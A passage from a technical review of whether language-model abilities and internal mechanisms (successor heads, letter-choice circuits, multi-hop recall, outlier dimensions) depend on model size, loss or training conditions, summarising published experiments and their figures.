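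*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of attention head across a wider range of model sizes, from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, and in three model families (Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2). These successor heads turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". The researchers gave each head a model's early representation of a token and checked whether the output favoured the correct successor over every other item in that sequence. They counted it as a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens in a set that included numbers, days, months and letters.

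The strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B relied on a fairly abstract representation of position. Gould and colleagues could approximately split a token's representation into one part for its position and another for its sequence:

$$r(\text{February})\approx v_{\text{second}}+v_{\text{month}}.$$

The researchers learned this split between position and sequence without using Roman numerals, then combined the position part of "VI" with the sequence part of "Monday". The result decoded to "Saturday", the sixth day counting from Monday. The method failed for I, V and X, which the model treated as letters of the alphabet. The researchers also trained a probe to read the last digit of ordinary numbers. When applied to items from the other sequences, the probe gave the last digit of the item's position for 94 out of 102 items, such as 2 for "December", the twelfth month.

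A mechanism shared by several kinds of sequence does not require a very large model, since successor heads appear in a model with 31 million parameters. The detailed tests of abstraction were done on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, however, so the smaller model may have a cruder version. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides evidence that a simpler mechanism, induction, also recurs across model sizes. In every Pythia model it examined above 70 million parameters, heads with the attention pattern typical of induction were concentrated among the heads that the model used for both common and rare tokens.

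Structure found in small models does not always recur in larger ones. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared circuits in Pythia and Qwen2.5 and found that how concentrated a circuit was depended more on the design of the attention layers than on the number of parameters. Within Qwen2.5, the circuits for recalling facts changed abruptly above a certain size and narrowed to a single bottleneck, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have given the wrong circuit for the larger ones.

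Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Their results also fit the capacity view, which predicts that models of every size learn the most useful skills and larger ones add to them. Tigges and colleagues themselves cite the similar timing across sizes as support for the theory of Michaud and colleagues. To separate the two views, researchers would have to take a mechanism from a large model, preferably a rare or abstract one, and look for a weak version of it in a small model.

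### Features obscured by interference

Superposition offers a reason why such a search might fail even when the small model has the feature, because features interfere more in a narrow model. For ν directions of length 1 in a space of width *m*, let κ be the largest overlap between any two, meaning the size of their dot product. It cannot fall below a limit set by the width:

$$\kappa^2\ge\frac{\nu/m-1}{\nu-1},$$

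which is close to 1/*m* when ν is much larger than *m*. Increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 halves the smallest possible κ, from 1/32 to 1/64. The resulting error depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls to a quarter. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* therefore predicts that

$$\text{loss}(m)\approx\frac{C}{m}+L_0,$$

where *L*₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on width, including the unpredictability of the text itself.

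The prediction held in artificial networks that stored all their features, unless a few features were far more common than the rest. When the networks stored only the most frequent features, the loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred, which broadly fits the capacity view. The researchers could move a network from one condition to the other by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights, while keeping the width and data the same. A narrow network may therefore lack a feature because of how it was trained as well as how much room it had.

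The fit to real language models, which gave an exponent of 0.91, covered the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between the vectors that these models use to score different tokens also fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m*. This supports the proposed geometry more directly than the loss does, but only for tokens. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* suggests that a stronger test would be whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics.

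Interference could make features much harder to find in narrower models. Guo and colleagues approximate it as random noise. If *E* features are active at strength 1 in a model of width *m*, the noise in each reading has a variance of about *E*/*m*. Suppose a model stores 100,000 features and 50 of them are active. At a width of 512, around 5,000 inactive features would appear active at more than half strength, far outnumbering the 50 that are active. At a width of 4,096, almost none would. Sparse autoencoders can do better than this simple readout, but they start from the same noisy vectors.

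The model's own later layers also start from those vectors. If they cannot separate a feature from the noise, the feature's direction makes little difference to the output. The narrow model may also have dropped the feature altogether. How likely that is depends on quantities that are hard to measure in real text. With a million features, the formula of Guo and colleagues puts the critical width at about 500 if 50 features are active at once, and at about 3,800 if 500 are, ignoring a constant of order one. A model of width 1,024 would store every feature in the first case and leave some out in the second.

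The theory also covers how a model stores features rather than how it computes them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* treats the loss from processing in the layers as a separate term, and predicts that this term will matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mainly added depth. A small model could have a clear direction for "accountant" and still lack the computation needed to activate it before the article "an".

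Some interventions suggest that models have structure too weak to show in their normal output. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites Snell and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning can unlock abilities that are present but inaccessible in smaller models. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may also build part of the ability. Hanna and Ameisen avoided this problem by amplifying the weak noun features in the mid-sized Qwen-3 models without changing the weights. Their success fits the gradual view, but the two smallest models had very few such features to amplify.

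## The view that training conditions matter more than size

A third group of researchers treats the number of parameters as one cause among several. The training text, objective, optimiser and length of training also affect what a model learns, so outlier dimensions, abilities and concepts found only in large models may depend on any of them.

Wei and colleagues defined emergence by scale, but they also listed cases that size does not explain. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion stayed near chance despite using more training compute. Wei and colleagues suspected that the difference came from PaLM's training text, which contained more code and more languages, and from details of its design, but the cost had kept anyone from testing these factors one by one. In another case, fine-tuning on written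 instructions at first helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but a second group later obtained similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

### Loss as a predictor of ability

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Pre-training is the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

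The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. All the models used the same English and Chinese corpus, tokeniser and architecture. About every 43 billion tokens, the researchers saved a copy of each model and tested it on 12 tasks, six in each language. The tasks covered factual questions, commonsense completion, reading comprehension, working out what pronouns refer to, exam questions and mathematical word problems.

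When the researchers plotted scores against loss, the three models followed the same curve on each task. A 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 6-billion-parameter model with the same loss did about equally well. When they plotted scores against training compute, the models followed different curves on most tasks. The researchers also trained 28 more models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The scores of these models also largely followed common curves when plotted against loss.

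On eight tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 (a perplexity of about 9) and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark; and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of word problems. The 28 smaller runs remained close to chance on all four.

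Du and colleagues also responded to the argument that metrics create such thresholds. The Brier score on exam questions, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve it without learning anything about the questions. Summed over four options, the score averages 1.5 for a model that always puts all its probability on the first option and 0.75 for one that spreads its probability evenly, though neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Before loss reached the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

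The evidence that size adds nothing once loss is known is fairly strong for the easier tasks, where Meta's LLaMA models and the Pythia models showed the same pattern. The evidence for the threshold comes from three model sizes from one group. Researchers could not check it with Pythia, whose largest model does no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, or with LLaMA, because Meta had not released the copies saved during training. Models with equal scores may also differ in internal structure. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with the same loss performed differently after fine-tuning because of their architecture. Repeated training runs by Baherwani and colleagues showed that chance also plays a part.

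### Why the threshold in parameters moves

If an ability depends on loss, the number of parameters it requires depends on everything else that affects loss. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters *N* roughly as

$$L(N)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and *N*₀ and α describe how much size helps. If the ability appears once loss falls to η, the smallest model that has it contains

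$$N^{*}=N_0\,(\eta-L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters.

Suppose η is 2.2, α is 0.25, *L*∞ is 1.9 and the threshold is 10 billion parameters. If more training text lowers *L*∞ to 1.8, the gap between *L*∞ and η grows from 0.3 to 0.4, and the threshold falls to 10 × (0.3/0.4)⁴, or about 3.2 billion. If α were 0.1, the same change would lower the threshold from 10 billion to about 560 million. An architecture that halves *N*₀ also halves the threshold. If there is so little text that *L*∞ is above 2.2, no model of any size acquires the ability.

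This could explain why GPT-3 and LaMDA learned the same arithmetic at sizes that differed by a factor of five. However, the figure of 2.2 does not apply to other model families, because loss also depends on the tokeniser and how predictable the corpus is. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model's loss on the same public text and correcting for vocabulary size.

### Data that produce in-context learning

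Average loss leaves out much of what a model has learned from its data. Du and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues (2022), who found that when the training corpus changes, lower perplexity does not always bring better in-context learning. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. It became well known through GPT-3, and researchers associated it with very large models.

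*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) reports in-context learning in a transformer with 12 layers and a width of 64, or about 600,000 parameters excluding the image encoder. Each training sequence showed eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels in its weights or copy a label from earlier in the sequence if the same character had appeared there. To see which it had learned to do, the researchers tested it on new characters with randomly assigned labels, which it could label reliably only by copying.

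The model learned to copy when the data were bursty, meaning that the character to be labelled had often appeared several times in the same sequence, and when there were many characters, each of them rare. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 strengthened in-context learning and weakened memorisation. Two other changes to the data also helped: giving each character several possible labels, with one used consistently within a sequence, and using 20 people's handwriting for each character instead of a single image.

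Most of these models either copied from the prompt or memorised, but did not do both. A single model kept both abilities when character frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the *k*-th most common character appears in proportion to 1/*k*. With 12,800 characters, the ten most common then make up about 29% of appearances, and the middle-ranked character makes up about one in 64,000. The model memorised the common characters and used the prompt for rare ones. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow the same law.

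Architecture mattered too. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, on the same data. These networks had the same depth, width and number of parameters, but they never did better than chance at in-context learning.

Chan and colleagues trained their models for about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded as the model came to rely on memorised labels, even though copying labels from the context would have solved every training sequence. The model's size stayed the same and its training loss kept falling throughout. A loss threshold cannot describe this decline, because in the formula used by Du and colleagues, performance improves as loss falls below the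 threshold.

Adding layers did not prevent the decline in in-context learning, but wider networks lost the ability more slowly. When the data allowed only memorisation or only in-context learning, extra width consistently improved memorisation but not in-context learning. Singh and colleagues therefore suspect that the two mechanisms compete for space in the residual stream and that width reduces this competition, so size may still matter. Penalising large weights preserved in-context learning for as long as they trained the networks.

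They did not test large language models, where they expected the many rare words of natural language to delay any decline. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) later found that in-context learning persisted in a similar small-scale task when the examples in the prompt matched the one to be labelled. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that training on next-token prediction predictably produces in-context learning. If texts come from several sources, a model can lower its loss by using the earlier tokens to infer their source. How well it does on a task in the prompt then depends on the range of tasks in its training data.

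### Small models that pass old thresholds

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, a benchmark of knowledge questions on many subjects. Models with 70 to 280 billion parameters did much better, and the researchers thought that answering questions on so many subjects might require that scale. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives a score of 63.6% for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the benchmark. When the model writes out its reasoning first, it scores 73.9%.

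Math word problems show a similar change. Prompting LaMDA to write out intermediate steps improved its answers only at 68 billion parameters and above. *AgentArk* (2026) measured Qwen3-1.7B at 69.1% on GSM8K and Qwen3-0.6B at 41.9%.

According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), all the Qwen3 models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens. That is 120 times as much text as was used for Pythia, whose 12-billion-parameter model does no better than chance on either benchmark. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so Qwen3-1.7B took about 3.7 × 10²³ operations. Wei and colleagues put GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³, which means Qwen3-1.7B took at least as much compute to train, though it is a hundredth of the size.

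The old and new scores are not directly comparable. The older models had only pre-training and a few examples in the prompt, while Qwen3-1.7B had further training for conversation and reasoning. Its pre-training text also included synthetic textbooks, questions and answers, and instructions, which may resemble the tests. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a pair of 1.9-billion-parameter models released to isolate the effect of instruction data in pre-training.

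A comparison within the Qwen family avoids some of these problems. Before any conversational training, the Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters performed about as well as the Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion, respectively. Qwen3 was trained on twice as much text, and this, along with other changes to the data and training, made up for roughly halving the model's size. The developer ran these evaluations itself, but the improvement is similar at every size.

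### What size still determines

Supporters of the capacity view can reply that size still matters among models trained the same way. With the text and architecture fixed, the formula for *L*(*N*) gives each size its own lowest reachable loss, and a small enough model never gets below the threshold. Larger models also reach it sooner. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) compared transformers of four sizes on an artificial prediction task and found that the larger ones lowered their loss earlier in training.

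Recent models still differ by size as well. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) gives average scores over repeated attempts at MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and at the 2024 AIME, a harder school competition:

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 42% | 1% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 70% | 11% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 81% | 23% |
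| 8 billion | 82% | 25% |
| 8 billion, after reinforcement learning | 90% | 56% |

Size makes a large difference among the smallest models but very little between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, then more than doubles the AIME score with no added parameters. The smallest models also trail partly because they are less reliable. Given eight attempts at each MATH500 problem, the smallest one solved 73% of them at least once.

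The second reply is that small models learn from larger ones. In distillation, a model learns to imitate the outputs of another, called the teacher. The Qwen Team used larger models as teachers for its smaller ones and found that this worked much better than reinforcement learning. It also used Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of the pre-training text. Qwen3-1.7B's scores may therefore depend partly on abilities that larger models had to learn first.

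A large teacher is not always necessary, though. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that models can benefit during pre-training from teachers weaker than themselves, and that in one comparison a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters gave better results than one with 8 billion. Distillation also does not increase a model's capacity, so if a model with 1.7 billion parameters can answer most GSM8K problems after learning from a teacher, it already had the capacity to do so and had lacked suitable training. The 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family may be closer to a real limit. In *AgentArk*, further distillation raised its score to as much as 53%, still well below the larger model's starting score.

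Most comparisons of internal structure change size and loss together, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. The Qwen-3 models in which Hanna and Ameisen looked for features such as "accountant" were all trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones probably also had lower loss. A fairer test would compare a small model with a copy of a large one saved earlier in training, when it had the same loss. If the feature appeared only in the large model, loss alone could not explain it. Results from Tigges and colleagues' study of circuits in the Pythia models suggest that the answer may vary by mechanism. Attention heads that copy names formed after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes. Larger models usually have lower loss by that point, so neither a size threshold nor a loss threshold fits the timing well.

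## Whether sudden gains in ability come from new internal mechanisms

When a model goes from chance to success on a task, at least three things could have changed inside it. A new component may have formed, such as an attention head that copies the right answer. Existing components may have become connected, so that one uses what another writes to the residual stream. Or the whole mechanism may already have been in place but previously too weak to outweigh competing signals.

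A multiple-choice question with four options shows how a weak signal could produce a jump in accuracy. Suppose a model's default score for the letter A is 1 point higher than for B, C or D, and its answering mechanism adds *s* points to the correct letter. If *s* is 0.9, the model always picks A and is right a quarter of the time. If *s* is 1.1, it is always right. But when the correct answer is B, this change in *s* raises the probability the model gives B only from 34% to 39%.

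To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have looked inside models that answer multiple-choice questions and questions that combine two facts.

### Choosing a letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tested three sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model on MMLU. They scored each model on the answer letter it chose and, separately, on the answer text to which it assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25%.

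| Chinchilla model | Correct by letter | Correct by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model apparently had a little of the knowledge but could not express it as an answer letter. To isolate this problem, the researchers wrote questions that needed no knowledge. Each question listed four short strings labelled A to D and named one of them, and the model had to give that string's letter. Only the largest model scored above chance.

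The smaller models' loss on these questions was ln 4, or about 1.39, the same as if they had divided their probability evenly among the four letters. In the example with *s* = 0.9, the loss would average about 0.90. The 7-billion-parameter model was therefore probably not close to the point where a weak signal becomes strong enough to determine the answer. However, the comparison includes no model between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so it can't show how abruptly the ability appears.

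Lieberum and colleagues then measured how much each part of the 70-billion-parameter model directly raised the score of the correct letter. 32 of its 5,120 attention heads and 13 feed-forward layers accounted for 80% of the positive effect. Some earlier heads appear to collect information from the text of the correct option. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the matching label, then copy its letter to the output. Other heads seem to amplify the result, and some mostly attend to one fixed letter regardless of the question.

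The correct letter heads only partly represent something like "second item in the list". Compressing the vectors that these heads use to find a label into three dimensions did not reduce performance when the labels were A to D. With random capital letters as labels, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the improvement in loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

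Lieberum and colleagues left much of the circuit unexplained. They did not trace how the model works out which option is right, and they could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effect mattered much less in patching experiments. They analysed the circuit only in the largest model. The 7-billion-parameter model may have lacked correct letter heads or had them without the information they need.

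Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the ability to answer multiple-choice questions appeared only at 70 billion parameters because such questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is hard. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) supports this with later work on open models. It used questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with four colours to choose from. Every model could produce "yellow" when there were no options, so errors on the multiple-choice version came from the format. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored well above chance, though Chinchilla had failed a similar test at 7 billion.

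As in Chinchilla, a few attention heads were mainly responsible for choosing the answer letter. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained to follow instructions, the choice depended mainly on one head in layer 24. Later layers raised the score of the chosen letter. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the model at first gave higher scores to A, B, C and D, although they weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right letters only at layer 29.

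Olmo's base model went from near chance to almost 100% on the colour questions between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, without any change in size. At 100,000 steps, the correct letter scored highest but didn't yet have most of the probability, and its lead kept growing with further training. Part of the mechanism therefore strengthened gradually after accuracy had jumped. The 20,000-step interval is too coarse to show how the mechanism began.

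Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that choosing an option and finding its letter are separate stages in answering a multiple-choice question. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B at the line break after the last option and again just before the answer. They then reassigned the letters without moving the options. Probes at the line break could still identify the correct option's position but not its new letter, while probes just before the answer could identify the letter but not the position.

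A model could therefore choose the right option but fail to connect it to a letter. This would fit the results for the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and a probe at the line break could test it. The multiple-choice evidence suggests that training matters more than size, since much smaller models can do the task and Olmo learned it at a fixed size.

### Combining two facts

A model can complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" without writing out any reasoning by first recalling that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recalling his mother. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, measured these steps separately in LLaMA-2, using 45,595 prompts that combined facts in 52 different ways.

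For the first step, they compared the prompt with one that named another song, such as "Thriller". They applied the model's final scoring step to activations from earlier layers and checked whether "Superstition" made Stevie Wonder's name more likely. For the second, they shifted the activations slightly towards his name. If the model was using the name, this should have made its predictions more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows how often each change went in the expected direction at the best layer, where chance is 50%.

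| LLaMA-2 model | First step: the name becomes more likely | Second step: the predictions become more similar |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 71% | 64% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 65% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 61% |

Even a tiny change in the right direction counts toward these figures, so they aren't accuracies. They suggest that larger models are better at recalling the intermediate name but no better at using it. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result from Press and colleagues (2023), who found that, as models grow, accuracy on single facts improves faster than accuracy on questions that combine them.

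The results behind the average vary widely by type of question. When the prompt asked for the founder of the university that a person had attended, the figure for the second step was between 81% and 86% at every model size. The 7-billion-parameter model can therefore connect some facts, so a general size limit can't explain why it fails to connect others. Yang and colleagues also warn that they tested only one route through the network, one layer at a time, and may have underestimated how often models combine facts.

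In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could separately recall the two facts needed to answer them, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied the activations at "Imagine" into a different prompt, which led the model to describe whatever they represented. If it described John Lennon, the model had completed the first step of identifying the performer.

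Across six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters, this method recovered the intermediate name for 41% to 78% of the wrong answers, about as often as for the right ones. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the name first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes identifies Lennon too late, after the layers that could have retrieved his spouse's name.

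To test this, researchers took activations from a later layer, put them back into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue. This gives the model more layers to finish its computation without changing its weights. In up to 66% of failures, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer.

The evidence that the name appears later in failures is mixed. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier than in successes. The 66% also depends on choosing the best pair of layers, and a model with 32 layers has almost 500 pairs, so some of the corrections may be due to chance. The experiment is still better evidence for a poor connection than for a missing component, since the model reached the right answer with the weights it already had.

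If models fail because they reach the second step too late in their layers, deeper models should do better, and size would play a role. But LLaMA-2 70B, with 80 layers, did no better on Yang and colleagues' measure of the second step than the 7-billion-parameter version, which has 32. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also questions whether models work through the facts in layer order, as this explanation assumes.

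Better scores on questions that combine facts may not reflect a better mechanism. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) points out that a model can answer some of these questions using words that often occur together in the training text. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from an incomplete version, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". Without such a check, researchers could mistake memorised associations for an improved ability to combine facts.

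### Success and failure at the same size

Training only one model at each size can be misleading. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports addition experiments that used 200 random seeds at each size. The training examples had up to 35 digits, and the test used 40. At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly.

Suppose every trained model scores either 0 or 100% on a task, and the share scoring 100% rises from 45% to 55% from one model size to the next larger one. Average accuracy rises by 10 points, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 100%. A researcher who trains one model of each size has about a 30% chance of seeing accuracy jump from 0 to 100%, a 20% chance of seeing it fall from 100% to 0, and a 50% chance of seeing no change.

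The real results followed this pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. Only larger models succeeded in most runs. These results support a limited form of the capacity view, because the task requires a minimum model size, but a typical single run would make that minimum look too high.

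To study larger models, the researchers randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models, then trained each whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the data came from MMLU, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the copies scored roughly 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so consistently with only 10%.

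More relevant data therefore had much the same effect as a larger model. But the comparison of sizes isn't entirely fair, because the larger model went through the data five times and the smaller one only twice. Most of each network also kept its original weights, so the experiment measures how reliably a model relearns a format, which may differ from how it first learns one. As with addition, the split was also visible in the loss.

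A larger model can also become more consistent without becoming more correct. In another experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. They could follow the English rule, which depends on sentence structure, or a simpler rule based on word order. With three layers, most models scored around 70% on sentences where the rules gave different answers. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they always applied the word-order rule.

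These splits are evidence against purely gradual improvement within each run. They don't show which part of the mechanism a failed run lacks.

### Predicting an ability by fine-tuning

If models that fail a task already have most of what it requires, a little extra training might be enough to make them succeed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues used this idea to predict when larger models would acquire an ability (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024). They used copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at different points in training, and measured progress by pre-training loss.

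On four benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter copies stayed at or very near chance when given only a few examples in the prompt, while the larger models eventually did better. After fine-tuning on a benchmark, models began to improve at a higher loss, which means earlier in pre-training. More fine-tuning data moved this point earlier still. Snell and colleagues described the pattern with

$$\text{performance}=B+A\max\bigl(E(D)-L,\,0\bigr),\qquad E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C,$$

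where *L* is pre-training loss, *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *E* is the loss at which performance starts to rise from its floor, *B*. They estimated the other constants from the 3-billion-parameter copies. Setting *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then predicted the threshold without fine-tuning.

They counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss, and they succeeded on all four benchmarks. To see how far ahead this worked, they repeated the predictions using only earlier, weaker copies. On MMLU, the first model past the threshold had taken 4.3 times as much training compute as the best model needed for a successful prediction. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (which tests judgements of grammar) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. Doubling both the parameters and the training text multiplies compute by four, so these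 predictions are fairly short-range. On GSM8K, one prediction failed even though another, made with less compute, had succeeded.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS, on which even LLaMA 2 70B solved only 0.16% of problems. They estimated the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this estimate because they had no larger model trained on the same data.

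The successful predictions support the gradual view, since models that still fail contain information about when larger ones will succeed. Fine-tuning may have supplied part of the mechanism, though. A few hundred examples often produced a shift. That is too few to teach most of the knowledge MMLU tests, but could be enough to teach the answer format. Snell and colleagues say they do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability already there.

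### Supplying the missing part

A more direct test is to supply only the part suspected to be missing. Baherwani and colleagues did this with the Pythia models that had learned simple tasks abruptly during training. They ran the same prompt through the last saved copy that failed a task and the first that succeeded. In the earlier copy, they made selected attention heads attend to the same tokens as in the later one. The earlier copy still used its own weights to calculate everything else.

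Doing this for up to 16 heads recovered most of the difference in the probability of the correct token. The earlier model could already use the information but didn't yet attend to the right places. This favours a new connection over an entirely new mechanism or one that was complete but slightly too weak. However, the later stages of training were only 1,000 steps apart, so other parts may have formed shortly before. The researchers also chose the heads with the largest effect on the prompt they were testing, and their largest model had only 410 million parameters.

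A similar experiment could show why a model fails to answer with letters. Researchers would identify the correct-letter heads in a copy of the model that succeeds, find the same heads in an earlier copy from the same training run, and try two changes there.

| Explanation for the failure | Amplify the heads' output | Make the heads attend to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The heads do not yet copy letters | Still fails | Still fails |
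| The heads work but do not receive the choice of option | Still fails | Succeeds |
| The whole mechanism works but is too weak | Succeeds | Likely to succeed |

Making a head attend to the correct label gives the model the answer, so researchers would also need to show with a probe that the model had already chosen the right option. They would also need to make the same changes to random heads to see whether any disturbance has a similar effect.

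To find out what role size plays, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several seeds, using small and large models with the same loss. If the small models never formed the heads, even when trained on more multiple-choice questions, that would support the capacity view. If they formed heads that worked but were weak, that would support the gradual view. If the extra questions were enough for them to form the whole mechanism, training would be the better explanation.

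## Whether size causes outlier dimensions and massive activations

A few coordinates of a language model's residual stream take values many times larger than the rest. The values in these outlier dimensions can be large for most tokens whatever the text is about, and the dimensions do not represent concepts such as French. They matter here because one of the best-known size thresholds, at 6.7 billion parameters, concerns these values. The evidence is also unusually direct, since anyone with access to a model's activations can read off the extreme values without a probe or a sparse autoencoder, and several groups have trained models from scratch to find out what produces them.

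An outlier dimension is a coordinate with unusually large values across many tokens and layers. Massive activations are extreme, nearly constant values at a few coordinates of a few tokens, often only the first token in the text. The two can share coordinates, and many papers discuss them together, but a result about one doesn't always hold for the other.

### The threshold at 6.7 billion parameters

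Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, examined ten models with between 117 million and 13 billion parameters. Four were GPT-2 models from OpenAI, five came from Meta, and one was EleutherAI's GPT-J. The researchers counted a coordinate as an outlier if it met three conditions:

- It takes values of magnitude 6 or more.
- It does so in at least 25% of the model's layers.
- It does so at 6% or more of the token positions in a sequence.

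Other coordinates usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5. The researchers chose 6 because handling every coordinate above that value separately was enough to stop compression from damaging the model. They set the other two limits so that only one coordinate would qualify in their smallest model.

Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected by outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions affected rose from 35% to 75%. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates.

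The models depend heavily on these few coordinates. When Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%, and the largest attention weight fell from an average of about 40% to about 20%. Removing seven random coordinates instead raised perplexity by 0.1%.

The rise looks much less sudden when plotted against perplexity instead of parameters. Dettmers and colleagues found that the share of layers affected then follows a smooth exponential curve, and concluded that there is nothing sudden about it. These are their figures for eight of the ten models:

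| Model | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Positions affected | Median size of the most common outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | 7 |
| Meta, 125 million | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
| Meta, 1.3 billion | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
| Meta, 2.7 billion | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
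| GPT-J, 6 billion | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
| Meta, 6.7 billion | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| Meta, 13 billion | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

(The values for GPT-J differ slightly from the 65% and 35% that the researchers give in their text.)

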